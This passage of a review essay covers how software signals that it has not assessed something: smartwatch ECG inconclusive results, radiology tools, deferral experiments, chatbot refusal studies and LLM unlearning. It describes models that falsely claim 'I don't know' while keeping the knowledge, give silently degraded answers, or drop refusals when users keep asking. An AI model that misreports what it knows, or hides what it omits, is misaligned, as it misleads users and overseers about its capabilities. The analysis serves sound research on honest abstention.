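A drug alert warns of a suspected danger, whereas an abstention notice means that the software has not assessed something. Many people already see such notices on smartwatches that record an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. The software labels a recording as atrial fibrillation, normal "sinus" rhythm or inconclusive.

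*Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation* reports that 15% of pooled recordings were inconclusive, with a rate of 20% for the Apple Watch. Noise and poor contact cause some of these results, and heart-rate limits cause others. Apple's software gives no reading below 50 or above 150 beats per minute, while the upper limit is 120 for Samsung and 100 for the Withings ScanWatch. These limits resemble a removed capability because the manufacturer knows beforehand which recordings the software will not classify.

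*Smartwatch Electrocardiograms for Automated and Manual Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation* reports Apple Watch results for 200 patients whose heart rhythm researchers knew from a standard ECG.

| Actual rhythm | Labelled atrial fibrillation | Labelled sinus rhythm | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation (100 patients) | 87 | 7 | 6 |
| Sinus rhythm (100 patients) | 1 | 86 | 13 |

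If the watch had shown "sinus rhythm" whenever it could not classify a recording, it would have wrongly reassured 13 of the 100 patients with atrial fibrillation instead of 7.

Overseers also need to know how an evaluation counts missing answers. In a study of 734 patients described in *Detection of Arrhythmias Using Smartwatches*, the Apple Watch detected 88% of atrial fibrillation cases when the researchers excluded unclassified recordings, but 69% when they counted those recordings as failures.

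People seem to act on these messages. *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation* followed patients after a procedure to treat atrial fibrillation and examined the first 1,093 recordings they sent in. Patients were more likely to send a recording labelled inconclusive, high heart rate or atrial fibrillation than one labelled sinus rhythm. Their caution made sense, since experts found atrial fibrillation in 68 of the 119 recordings labelled "high heart rate". These patients knew they had a heart condition and had someone to send the recordings to, so healthy watch owners may behave differently.

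*Remote Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring in the Era of Smart Wearables* points out that a physician then has to read the unclassified recordings. In *Continuous smartwatch monitoring after atrial fibrillation ablation*, 20 patients made 3,604 recordings in a year, and 185 (5%) were inconclusive, or about nine per patient. If a physician spent two minutes on each, an assumed figure, a clinic with 1,000 such patients would spend roughly 300 hours a year on them. Good data on how long physicians actually spend seem to be lacking.

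Radiology software may fail to process scans much less often than drug-safety alerts appear. In *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies*, a tool that looks for bleeding in the brain rejected 46 of 4,992 head scans (0.9%) because of poor image quality. A "not processed" message that appeared this rarely would be unlikely to tire anyone. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* describes a small window that lists the scans flagged as positive. The message would be most useful beside a display like this, because an unprocessed scan would be missing from the list, just as a negative scan would be.

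These messages are useful partly because they single out particular cases, and sometimes the user can fix the problem. Someone with an inconclusive ECG can sit still and try again, or wait for their heart rate to fall. Trying again will never recover a removed capability, so a notice about the removal should make clear that it is permanent. Otherwise users may waste time retrying or, like the laboratory worker with an unidentified colony, repeat a dangerous step.

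### Where to put the notice

A notice that a tool no longer assesses a condition is the same on every scan. A reader who remembers the first notice learns nothing new from later ones, so nearly all of them are the kind of repeated alert that Ancker and colleagues found clinicians ignoring. The table compares four places to put the notice in the earlier example of 10,000 scans, assuming that readers read 50 scans per session.

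| Placement | Times shown | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption on each scan | 10,000 | Readers can't easily miss it at first | Readers must dismiss it each time and will probably stop reading it |
| Result field on each scan | 10,000 | Replaces the misleading "negative" without an extra click | Readers may skim past it |
| Once per session | 200 | Reminds readers before they start | Readers may forget it, and it does not reach others who see the report later |
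| Documentation | Only when someone looks it up | Costs readers no attention and can give overseers the full details | Many readers will never see it |

Changing "negative" to "not assessed" in the result field corrects a message that readers already see instead of adding another. Most of the evidence on alert fatigue comes from messages that interrupt work or require a response, so it gives little reason to leave a false "negative" on the screen. The corrected result can also stay in the patient's record, where the next doctor will find it.

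The suicide-screening trial, in which few clinicians acted on the quiet icon, may not be strong evidence against this option, because the icon had to persuade them to do an additional task. A radiologist is going to examine the scan anyway, so "not assessed" only has to avoid suggesting that the software has already checked it. It may not work as well as the direct announcement to the medical students, who heard it before they began and knew it applied to everything in front of them. One line listing all the unassessed items would probably work better than a long column of "not assessed" entries.

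Prescribing software often has no result field, and the best substitute may be a short list of the missing checks at the start of a session. Someone who logs in every day might still start to ignore the list, so a developer could show it less often once the user has seen it several times. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* suggests a similar limit of two or three reminders about smoking per visit.

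Interruptions are better kept for new information or serious danger. Hospital staff and software designers interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* supported the idea that an alert should interrupt only in proportion to how critical the matter is. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Best Practices for Reducing Unnecessary Medication Alerts* (2025) likewise recommends limiting interaction alerts to severe risks. Removing a check that people rely on can justify an interruption the first time each person opens the changed software. Showing the alert at each person's first login, instead of on the date of the update, would also reach residents who join the hospital months later.

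## Experiments on what an abstention should say

An abstention message can state only that the system has not answered, or it can add a reason, a partial answer or another place to look. Some researchers have tested such messages by measuring how accurately people judge the cases that an AI passes to them. Others have asked people how they feel about a chatbot's refusals. The messages people like best do not always help them make good decisions.

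### Camera-trap photographs

Conservationists study wild animals with camera traps, which take a picture when something moves nearby. In the Snapshot Serengeti project, about seven in ten pictures contain no animal, because something like heat or wind set off the camera. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, designed a system that filters out empty pictures and defers to a person when its AI is unreliable.

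The AI gives each picture *x* a score *m(x)* between 0 and 1 for its confidence that the picture contains an animal. The system defers to a human if the score lies between two thresholds, θ₁ ≤ *m(x)* ≤ θ₂, and otherwise uses the AI's prediction. The researchers searched for the thresholds that made the AI and a human most accurate together, with a limit on how many pictures the human had to check. They chose a deferral rate of 1%, which would leave people about 1,000 pictures to check each month instead of 109,000.

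The search used labels from volunteers who had worked without the AI, so it depended on the assumption that people judge a picture the same way whether or not they know an AI has deferred on it. To test this, Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 people online and gave each of them 80 pictures on which the AI had deferred. Each person judged 20 pictures under each of four displays, which showed the AI's prediction, the fact that it had deferred, both or neither. The researchers chose the pictures so that half contained an animal and the AI was right on half of them, so guessing would also score 50%. Participants had practised on ten examples, nine of which the AI got right, and did not know that the AI had deferred on every picture in the main task.

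| Display | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 58.4% |
| Deferral status only | 61.9% |
| Prediction only | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

The two approximate figures follow from averages in the paper. Telling people that the AI had deferred, without giving its prediction, raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points compared with telling them nothing (*p* < 0.001). Showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% on average (*p* = 0.003).

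When the prediction was wrong, people who saw only the prediction were right 41.9% of the time, worse than guessing, compared with 50.6% under the other displays. Compared with seeing nothing, a wrong prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, while a correct one raised it by only 5.1. Bondi and colleagues suggest that this is because people without any message already agreed with the AI on 69.6% of the pictures it got right, but on only 44.9% of those it got wrong, so a correct prediction could change fewer answers. If the two effects stayed the same size, displaying the prediction would help once the AI was right about more than 63% of the deferred pictures.

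The researchers believe the deferral message helped because people inferred that the picture was difficult and concentrated harder. They did not test this directly, and suggest that future experiments record how long people take. They also warn that the results are unlikely to hold for every dataset, use or level of expertise. Two experts on the Serengeti pictures took the same survey, and both did better when they knew about the deferral, but the combined effects of the displays differed slightly.

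The explanation may not apply to a removed capability. A deferral on one picture suggests that the picture is hard, whereas a notice that software no longer checks for a condition applies equally to obvious and subtle cases. Readers might still look more carefully, but only because they know the software has not checked for the condition.

### The prediction-only display and the silent zero

The prediction-only display resembles a silent zero because the user gets an ordinary answer without being told of a known reason to distrust it. In the experiment, the system had already rejected the prediction on the screen. After a removal, the developer knows that the tool's "negative" carries no information.

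A silent zero is always negative, but half of the AI's wrong predictions were false alarms, in which it reported an animal in an empty picture. The 41.9% therefore combines misses with false alarms and can't be used to estimate how many cancers a radiologist would miss. The AI was also wrong on half the pictures, whereas a silent zero for a rare condition is nearly always correct, so users get few chances to learn that it is worthless.

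The four displays appeared in the same session, which may have made the unmarked predictions more persuasive. Participants who saw the deferral message on some pictures might have assumed the AI was confident about the rest. Users could draw the same conclusion from a notice that appears on only some of the affected scans.

The display with both messages is like a "negative" result with a warning beside it. People did about as well with it as with no message, and worse than with the deferral status alone. This supports replacing a meaningless "negative" with "not assessed" rather than keeping it and adding a warning.

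### Clinicians who missed more treatments

A newer experiment with clinicians is less encouraging. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, 2025) recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states and gave each nine written cases based on real patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these, or none. The clinicians decided separately whether to give antibiotics, diuretics and steroids.

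Everyone handled the first three cases without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw the AI's score for each condition, on a scale from "unlikely" to "likely". The other 134 saw the same scores, except that "the model defers to you" replaced any score likely to be harmful. The researchers knew the true diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction. To imitate an imperfect system, they also withheld a few correct ones, which made up about 11% of all withheld predictions. Before starting, the clinicians in the deferral group had to confirm that a deferral meant the patient might or might not have the condition and that they should make their own assessment.

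The table covers only the predictions that the system would withhold.

| | No AI | AI prediction displayed, usually wrong | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Necessary treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

The deferral message eliminated nearly all of the extra unnecessary treatments but none of the extra misses. For a patient who had the condition, a wrong prediction meant a score on the "unlikely" side. The 41% therefore roughly measures how people respond to a false negative, and replacing the false negative with an explicit abstention made no difference. The reduction in unnecessary treatment would not help after a capability is removed, because it came from withholding false alarms, and a silent zero never produces any.

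This result conflicts with the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which students missed far fewer errors when they knew the software was not checking. One likely reason is that the students knew it was checking nothing, while the clinicians saw a deferral on one condition beside predictions for the others. Users of a product that has lost one capability and kept the rest are in a position more like the clinicians'.

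Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations for the misses. Clinicians may have taken the deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed at the start that it did not mean this. Or the predictions shown for other conditions may have brought those conditions to mind more readily, making the deferred one seem less likely. Clinicians rated the cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 without AI), so recognising that a case was difficult was evidently not enough to prevent misses.

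The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain some of the difference between the first and last columns. The order can't explain why deferring prevented no more misses than displaying a usually wrong prediction, because the researchers assigned clinicians to those two groups at random and both groups saw the AI at the same stage. The clinicians were also answering an online survey, without the pressure of treating a real patient.

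Experience with such a tool may reduce the misses associated with deferrals. The miss rate was 13 points higher with deferrals than without AI among the 181 clinicians who had never used one at work, but only 2 points higher among the 78 who had. The comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians, so something other than experience could explain the difference.

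The 10,000-scan example assumed that a notice raises readers' detection from 60% back to 80%. If a notice worked no better than "the model defers to you" did here, it would prevent no misses and would be useful only to overseers and to doctors who read the report later. So a developer can't assume that every honestly worded notice will prevent misses.

### When the AI passes on many cases

Salehi, Chiou and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Deferral in a Human-AI Joint Face-Matching Task*, varied how often an automated face-verification system passed decisions to people, as it might in security screening. Higher deferral rates went with higher sensitivity but also a heavier workload, slower throughput and less trust in the AI. Removing a capability raises the deferral rate for its tasks to 100%, so an employer that does this may need to give staff more time.

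*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) proposes managing the workload by tracking how much a person has already done. Its method assumes that people improve at first and then decline as they tire, and uses this to decide whether to send them each case. This works only if the AI can take over when the person is tired. If the developer has removed the AI's ability to judge the case, sending it back to the AI would produce a silent zero.

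The mix of deferred cases can cause errors too. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found that systems trained on imbalanced data tend to defer on the rarer class. In a set of chest X-rays where 3.21% of the training images showed a collapsed lung, three deferral methods deferred on 38% to 48% of the collapsed-lung images while deferring on about 10% of all images.

The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 deferred pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Participants received no feedback and were not told what share of the pictures were smooth. They correctly classified 72% of the smooth galaxies when half of the pictures were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. Past research on visual search would predict the opposite, that people overlook whatever is rare. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people became uneasy after repeatedly giving the same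 answer and switched when they should not have. An exploratory analysis supports this because, in groups with an uneven mix, people's switches were more often wrong after longer runs of the same answer.

Accuracy did not fall over the 150 pictures, so fatigue is an unlikely cause. The researchers suggest telling people that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, but did not test such a message. A hospital that sends one kind of case to human readers after removing an AI capability could tell them roughly what share to expect. If it doesn't know the share, a guess might introduce a new bias.

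### How people rate chatbot refusals

Chatbot refusals are explicit abstentions that users see often. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of refusal in two studies, one about technical limits and one about restrictions set by company policy. The styles were a brief refusal without a reason, a factual one, an opinionated one and a diverting one. Participants found the brief refusal more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting style.

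Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, ran a larger comparison with 480 people in the United States, each of whom rated eight responses. The researchers gave participants a question and a motive for asking it. A request for classic jokes, for example, might come from someone compiling a light-hearted book or from someone who wanted to adapt the jokes to offend people. The response could be a full answer or any of four kinds of refusal:

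| Response | What the user sees | How people rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | A short statement that the chatbot can't answer | Worst overall |
| Refusal with a reason | The same, with an explanation | Better than a flat refusal, and slightly better than redirection, especially for transparency |
| Redirection | A refusal to give specifics, with an offer of related information | Better than a flat refusal |
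| Partial help | General information, with no statement that anything is missing | Best of the four |

People preferred a full answer over any of these, even when they had been assigned a malicious motive. Partial help lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction, transparency and willingness to use the chatbot again by less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

Zheng and colleagues designed the partial-help responses to be "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete" and to contain no explicit refusal. In the terms used for removed capabilities, this is silent degradation. Participants still rated these responses as more transparent than an open refusal, which suggests that transparency ratings can't establish whether users know what they are missing.

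Participants' views about what the chatbot should have done also depended heavily on what it did, even after the researchers accounted for the motive. This makes approval a weak argument for any particular design. Zheng and colleagues recommend partial help to combine safety with a good experience. That may be reasonable for jokes, where a vague answer does little harm, but someone who asks which medicines are dangerous together could act on a partial list without realising it is incomplete.

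The stated reason for a refusal also affects how people receive it. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed almost 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time, refusals for technical reasons 16% and refusals for ethical reasons 8%. When the competing answer was an ordinary one, technical refusals won 13% of the time and ethical refusals 4%. Ethical refusals did better when the request was plainly sensitive, as with illegal content, and when the refusal's wording was detailed and related to the question. People chose their own questions, so some of the gap between ethical and technical refusals may come from differences in what they asked.

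These votes give developers an incentive to describe a deliberate removal as a technical limitation. "This model can't do that" may be literally true after unlearning or filtered training, and users may resent it less than a statement about policy. But an overseer who reads it could think the missing capability is a defect rather than a deliberate choice. This matters less to a user who only needs to know whether to look elsewhere, provided the notice makes clear that trying again will not help.

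Reasons for refusing become somewhat less appealing with repetition. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people in the United States rate 18 responses from a supposed AI system. Each group saw zero, two or four refusals. Some refusals gave a short reason, either that the system could not find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. The table gives average satisfaction with the refusals on a scale from 1 to 5.

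| Refusals out of 18 | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The improvement was statistically significant with two refusals but not with four. People who saw four refusals with reasons read each of the two reasons twice, so repeating the reasons may have mattered as well as the frequency of refusals, as repetition may have with clinicians' reminders. It may therefore make sense to give the full reason for a permanent gap once and keep later notices short.

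Nahar and colleagues also tested whether a system that sometimes refuses would seem more careful, leading people to trust its other answers more. Participants rated the answers as equally accurate whether or not the system ever refused. Those with a stronger preference for definite answers gave refusing systems lower ratings overall. Developers who add abstentions should not expect users to rate the system more highly for it.

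Zheng's and Nahar's experiments both used responses written in advance, and participants could not ask follow-up questions. The researchers asked whether participants would use the system again, but did not measure whether they later found a correct answer elsewhere. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a classification of refusals, cites research on mental health support in which a refusal can affect a person's continuing relationship with the chatbot. One-off ratings are likely to miss this effect.

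### OpenAI's safe-completions

A partial answer can include a statement of what it omits. In August 2025, OpenAI described how it had trained its language model GPT-5 to give partial answers more often. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier models learned to judge whether a request was harmful and then either complied or refused. Slight changes in wording could produce opposite results. The older model o3 gave full technical details when asked about setting off fireworks material electrically, but flatly refused a blunter request for the same information.

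The newer method judges the answer instead of the request. Researchers first train the model on examples of three kinds of response. It answers harmless requests directly, gives only general guidance when details would be dangerous, and refuses with a brief reason and some alternatives when it can't safely help at all. In a second stage, the model generates answers and receives a reward for each one:

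*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is compliance with OpenAI's safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A severe violation scores *s* = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but earns little because *h* is low.

GPT-5's reply to the fireworks question lists the kinds of detail it will not give, such as currents and battery types, and explains that they could enable harm. It then refers the user to professional standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offers a circuit template without numbers. The list of omissions mostly repeats the user's request, so it gives a would-be misuser little new technical information, although it confirms that there is a barrier.

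The training does not guarantee this openness. An answer can score high on helpfulness by directly serving the user's request or by helping indirectly, for example with a well-explained refusal or good alternatives. The reward has no separate term for disclosing an omission, so a general answer that seems useful could score well without mentioning the missing details. OpenAI's evaluation has the same gap, since it gives a partial answer 3 out of 4 for helpfulness whether or not the user can tell that it is partial.

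Yuan and colleagues report better results with the new method than with refusal training. Human reviewers compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using 2,000 requests related to illegal behaviour. They judged 90% of the new method's answers safe, compared with 87% for refusal training. They found the new method's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons, and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The reviewers counted an answer as safe if it was unlikely to help someone cause harm, but they did not assess whether an honest user would make a worse decision after reading an incomplete answer.

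Another method, *ALTSTEER* (2026), stays closer to explicit abstention. It adjusts a model's internal activity as it answers so that the response keeps its refusal and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. The paper contrasts this with methods that replace the refusal with safe content, which may not show the user that the model declined anything.

### Satisfaction and better decisions

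Nahar's experiment is the clearest evidence against choosing a design by its satisfaction ratings. Besides refusals, participants saw correct answers and answers the researchers had deliberately made false. They were most satisfied with the correct answers, but preferred the false ones to refusals, even though they rated the false ones as less accurate. Average satisfaction with all responses was also slightly lower in the group that saw two explained refusals (3.21) than in the group that saw none (3.38), although half of the responses in the second group were false.

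If a company used satisfaction ratings to choose between a silent zero and an explicit abstention, it could easily choose the silent zero. A model trained on users' preferences could likewise learn to give silent zeros. Participants in this experiment judged general questions selected by the researchers, so a wrong answer had no consequences for them. People who later discover that software misled them about their own health might feel differently, but a rating taken immediately after the answer would not record that.

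Invented answers affect decisions. Nahar and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI-generated persona made up answers to 52% of the questions it had no basis for answering. When it did, users were more likely to get those questions wrong, and they accepted the false answer more than half the time. Nahar and colleagues also cite a finding that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduce people's reliance on a model. Neither result shows which wording of a full abstention leads to the best decisions.

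The studies of deferral measure decisions but test very few wordings. Bondi and colleagues compared a deferral message with none, and Jabbour and colleagues used a single sentence. The refusal studies compare many wordings but mostly measure feelings. None of these experiments varies the wording of an abstention and counts the resulting errors.

### Elements of a notice

For the scanning tool, a notice might read: "Condition X: not assessed. This software no longer checks any scan for it. The patient may still have it." The evidence is stronger for some of these elements than for others.

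| Element | Evidence in favour | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| "Not assessed" in place of a prediction | People judged deferred pictures more accurately with the deferral status alone than with a prediction as well | Whether it prevents misses when the tool still reports other conditions |
| A statement that the patient may still have the condition | Clinicians missed treatments after a vaguer message | Whether repeating this beside the result reduces misses |
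| A brief reason | People are more satisfied with occasional refusals that include one | Any effect on decisions |
| Another source or method | People prefer redirection to a flat refusal | Whether they use the source, and whether it helps |
| A statement that the gap is permanent | None from these experiments | Whether it stops people from retrying |
| The expected share of affected cases | People made more errors when an unexplained mix was lopsided | Whether knowing the share restores accuracy |

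The most useful next experiment would repeat the clinical study with the AI's ability to assess one medical condition permanently removed. Researchers could randomly assign clinicians to see "unlikely", a blank, "not assessed" or the longer notice for that condition, and include a group that works without AI throughout. If the true miss rates were 41% with one wording and 31% with another, a simple calculation suggests that about 360 judgements of affected patients per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The real number would be higher because each clinician would judge several patients.

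## Models made to forget or never shown the data

A scanning tool can display "not assessed" because a programmer wrote those words into its result field. A language model generates its own answers, so after a developer removes a subject from it, the model abstains only if its training leads it to. Most removal methods, whether they use unlearning or filter the training data, do not include training to abstain.

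### What the forget loss leaves open

Unlearning begins with a forget set, the data or questions whose content the developer wants to remove, and a retain set, which represents what the model should keep. Training then minimises a quantity that Gu and colleagues write, in essence, as

*L* = *L*(forget) + λ × *L*(retain).

The retain term, weighted by λ, rises if the model gets worse at the material it should keep. In many methods, the forget term falls as the model becomes less likely to give the old answer.

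Suppose a model gives "civil engineer" a 90% probability as the answer to a question, and unlearning lowers this to 1%. The lost 89 percentage points must move to other outputs. The forget term is equally low whether they move to "judge", a row of symbols or "I don't know", and the retain term does not cover the question. The user therefore sees whichever wording is now most probable, although nobody chose it.

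The table shows how the training in each of the three families of unlearning methods leads to its usual output.

| Family | What the training does | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature randomisation, such as RMU | Pushes the model's internal activity on forget-set text in a random direction | Fluent invention, sometimes broken text |
| Gradient ascent, such as NPO | Makes the correct answer less probable | Repeated symbols and damage to other abilities |
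| Refusal training | Teaches the model to reply with phrases such as "I don't know" | A refusal, with most of the knowledge intact |

Ordinary training lowers −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct answer, while gradient ascent raises −log *p*. Since −log *p* has no upper limit as *p* approaches zero, gradient ascent can keep changing the model long after it has stopped giving the answer. The model that Gu and colleagues used answered 1,591 questions correctly in a test of world knowledge before unlearning. After gradient ascent, it answered 53 correctly and no longer followed instructions.

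NPO (negative preference optimisation) compares the model with a frozen copy of the original to keep training under control. Gu and colleagues argue that it has the same flaw as plain gradient ascent, but the loss function they give levels off as the old answer becomes unlikely. Their NPO model also fell to 53 correct answers, so levelling off was not enough to protect it. A variant called SimNPO kept 1,332. The researchers downloaded these models from a public site rather than tuning each one themselves, and other settings might have done less damage.

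The family of removal method does not fully determine the output. In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked models about the father of a fictional author. An RMU model replied with disconnected words and numbers. A guardrail that alters the question before it reaches the model produced a wrong answer, "a respected Judge". When the question described the author without naming them, both systems returned the true answer, civil engineer.

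Kim and colleagues' method, CURE, compares a draft answer with a list of forbidden facts and rewrites the draft if it contains one. On indirect questions, CURE cut leaks by 69.2%, while RMU cut them by 6.7% and the guardrail by 11.2%. But CURE replaces the fact with a plausible falsehood. In the paper's example, it made the father an artist in one answer and a chef in another. This is silent degradation, which CURE could have avoided by displaying a notice when it identified the forbidden fact.

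### How often unlearned models refuse

Gu and colleagues measured abstention directly, using Zephyr 7B, a fairly small language model, and WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about biology that could be misused. They asked each model about 1,200 of these as open questions and counted the replies that refused or expressed uncertainty. After each refusal, they asked the model whether it was "really sure" that it did not know, and counted the refusal as stable if the model confirmed it or refused again.

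| Version of the model | Refused at first | Refused in both rounds | Share of refusals that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.85% | 1.53% | 83% |
| RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% | 14% |
| RMU, then "I don't know" training | 63.41% | 26.17% | 41% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86% | 45.42% | 75% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.31% | 63.00% | 98% |

BLUR is another method of feature randomisation, and ReVa is the researchers' own addition.

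The RMU model refused about 16 of the 1,200 questions and maintained about two of those refusals. Even the 16 may be an overestimate, because the researchers detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, and this search wrongly flagged 2.3% of non-refusals when checked against another language model's judgements. RMU had removed most of the knowledge, yet the model still answered nearly every question. Reminding such models to refuse when unsure did little to help.

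Refusal training has the opposite weakness. In a second model, with 8 billion parameters, it raised the refusal rate from 5.9% to 15.0%, but accuracy on the multiple-choice version of the questions barely fell, from 71.1% to 70.7%. Only 35% of those refusals persisted after the follow-up.

Some of the replies used in this training, such as "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism", state a policy without claiming ignorance. A model that still has the knowledge can give that reply truthfully, whereas "I don't know" would be false. The scoring counts both as refusals, but an overseer who reads "I don't know" may conclude that the knowledge is gone.

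If a model drops its refusal when the user persists, a model that has had only refusal training may give the correct answer, while one that has undergone RMU is more likely to guess because it has little of the knowledge left. The user may trust that guess more because they had to ask twice.

### How ReVa works

RMU and ReVa both move the model's internal activity when it reads forget-set text. For activity *a*, RMU reduces the squared distance

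‖*a* − *c* × *u*‖²,

where *u* is a random direction and *c* sets how far to push. ReVa replaces *u* with a direction *r* that represents not knowing.

To find *r*, the researchers wrote 20 questions that no model could answer, such as how many neurons a particular man has in his brain, and instructed the model to say it didn't know. They recorded its activity just before it began each reply and averaged the 20 recordings. They trained the model on the biology texts it was supposed to forget, so that these texts produced activity close to that average. Adjusting the 18th of the model's 32 layers worked best.

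Training with ReVa took about six minutes on two graphics processors, compared with three and a half hours for refusal training. The model kept its general knowledge, answering 1,592 questions correctly. But ReVa works only after another method has removed the knowledge. When Gu and colleagues applied it to the original model, accuracy stayed at 64.7% and refusals rose only to 2.4%.

ReVa's refusals are still unreliable. The model answered 39% of the questions on the first attempt. In a longer test with reworded follow-ups, the refusal rate fell from 64.0% in the first round to 25.5% in the fifth, so a person who keeps asking will usually get an answer. Most of these answers are probably wrong, because the model's multiple-choice accuracy was 30.6%, where guessing would give 25%. The experiments cover only one subject, so they don't show how ReVa would handle private facts or copyrighted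 books.

### A false "I don't know"

Abstention seems easier to measure with multiple-choice questions, because the researcher can add "I don't know" as a fifth option and count how often the model picks it. By this measure, models unlearned with gradient ascent looked the most honest.

Gu and colleagues exposed the mistake by replacing the fifth option, "I don't know", with "I like the weather in California". After unlearning with NPO, the 8-billion-parameter model chose the fifth option 71.0% of the time with the original wording and 71.1% with the sentence about the weather. The model was avoiding the first four letters regardless of the text beside the fifth.

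The researchers then moved the special option to a random position in each question. The Zephyr model unlearned with NPO chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the weather sentence 17.7% of the time, both close to the 20% expected from guessing. Of the six versions in this test, only the original model clearly preferred "I don't know", choosing it 9.9% of the time and the weather sentence 3.7%. Although "I don't know" was a more fitting answer for the unlearned models, their choices showed less sign of depending on its meaning.

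ReVa did not solve this problem. Its model refused 60.9% of open questions but chose "I don't know" on fewer than 8% of multiple-choice ones. A refusal rate measured in one format may not hold in another, so a developer whose product uses menus or fixed labels needs to test abstention in that format.

### Honest ignorance

*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, from October 2026, gives the goal a name, "honest ignorance", and sets three conditions for it:

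- When the model has to choose among several answers, its ranking of them should give no usable clue to the correct one.
- The model should say that it lacks the forgotten information, and should keep answering other questions.
- Its other abilities should stay as they were.

The first condition rules out ranking the correct answer last as well as first. If a model always ranked it last, anyone who noticed could recover it by picking the lowest-ranked option.

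The researchers taught image-and-text models about fictitious people, each with a photograph and a short biography, and then tried to make the models forget 5% of these people. Two training channels ran at the same time.

The knowledge channel lowers the probability of only the words that carry the fact, such as the last two words in "The person's name is Jasper Norwood". The behaviour channel trains the model on what to answer instead, which the forget loss does not specify. The model writes its own replies to a question, and a frozen copy of the original, prompted with a statement that it knows nothing about the person, scores each possible next word. The model then learns to match those scores. The frozen copy can still produce the name and tends to complete it if a reply contains the beginning, so the researchers delete the forgotten words from its scores. Separate training on the retain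 set keeps the model from refusing everything.

The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter version on 120 questions about the forgotten people. In the last column, the model had to pick one of four options.

| Version | Replied "I don't know" | Correct when free to decline | Correct when forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0% | 61.7% | 64.2% |
| Instructed to say "I don't know" | 100% | 0% | 43.3% |
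| Internal activity steered towards refusal | 92.5% | 0% | 45.8% |
| Unlearned with both channels | 70% | 5.0% | 15.8% |

The instruction and the steering left the model's stored knowledge unchanged. Both appear to remove all of it in the first two columns of figures, but when the model had to choose an answer, it picked the right one far more often than the 25% expected from guessing.

The paper's results suggest that forgetting and refusal depend on each other, although its title refers to decoupling them. Forced-choice accuracy was 58.3% with the knowledge channel alone, 50.0% with the behaviour channel alone, and 15.8% with both. Without the retain-set training, the model refused every question about the people whose information it was supposed to retain.

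### Is 1.67% too low?

The lowest score in the paper's main comparison is 1.67%, or two correct answers out of 120, for the version with 4 billion parameters. If the model had been forced to choose each time, this score would violate the first condition. Guessing should give about 30 correct answers, and the probability of getting two or fewer is less than one in a trillion. Someone could also rule out the model's choice and guess among the remaining three options, which would succeed 32.8% of the time.

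But the model could decline to answer on this test, and the scoring counts refusals as wrong answers. The 1.67% therefore doesn't separate refusals from mistakes and can't show whether the model meets the condition.

The researchers report a forced-choice score only for the larger version. It answered 19 questions correctly (15.8%), which is also fewer than guessing should give. Chance alone would produce a score that low only about 1% of the time. However, ruling out the model's choice and guessing among the other three options would succeed only 28.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among all four. When the researchers rotated the options through all four positions, accuracy was 27.7%, which suggests that the order of the options caused part of the shortfall.

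On these questions, the larger version comes close to meeting the condition, but 120 questions are too few to rule out a modest leak. By a standard calculation, a tester would need about 600 to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 30% from guessing.

The gap was larger on a separate set of questions. When the researchers reworded the questions and altered the photographs, the larger version answered 40.0% correctly, compared with 60.8% before unlearning. It had answered only 3.9% correctly when they changed just the wording, so the altered photographs probably made the difference. The model may have learned to claim ignorance about particular pictures more than about the people in them.

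### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

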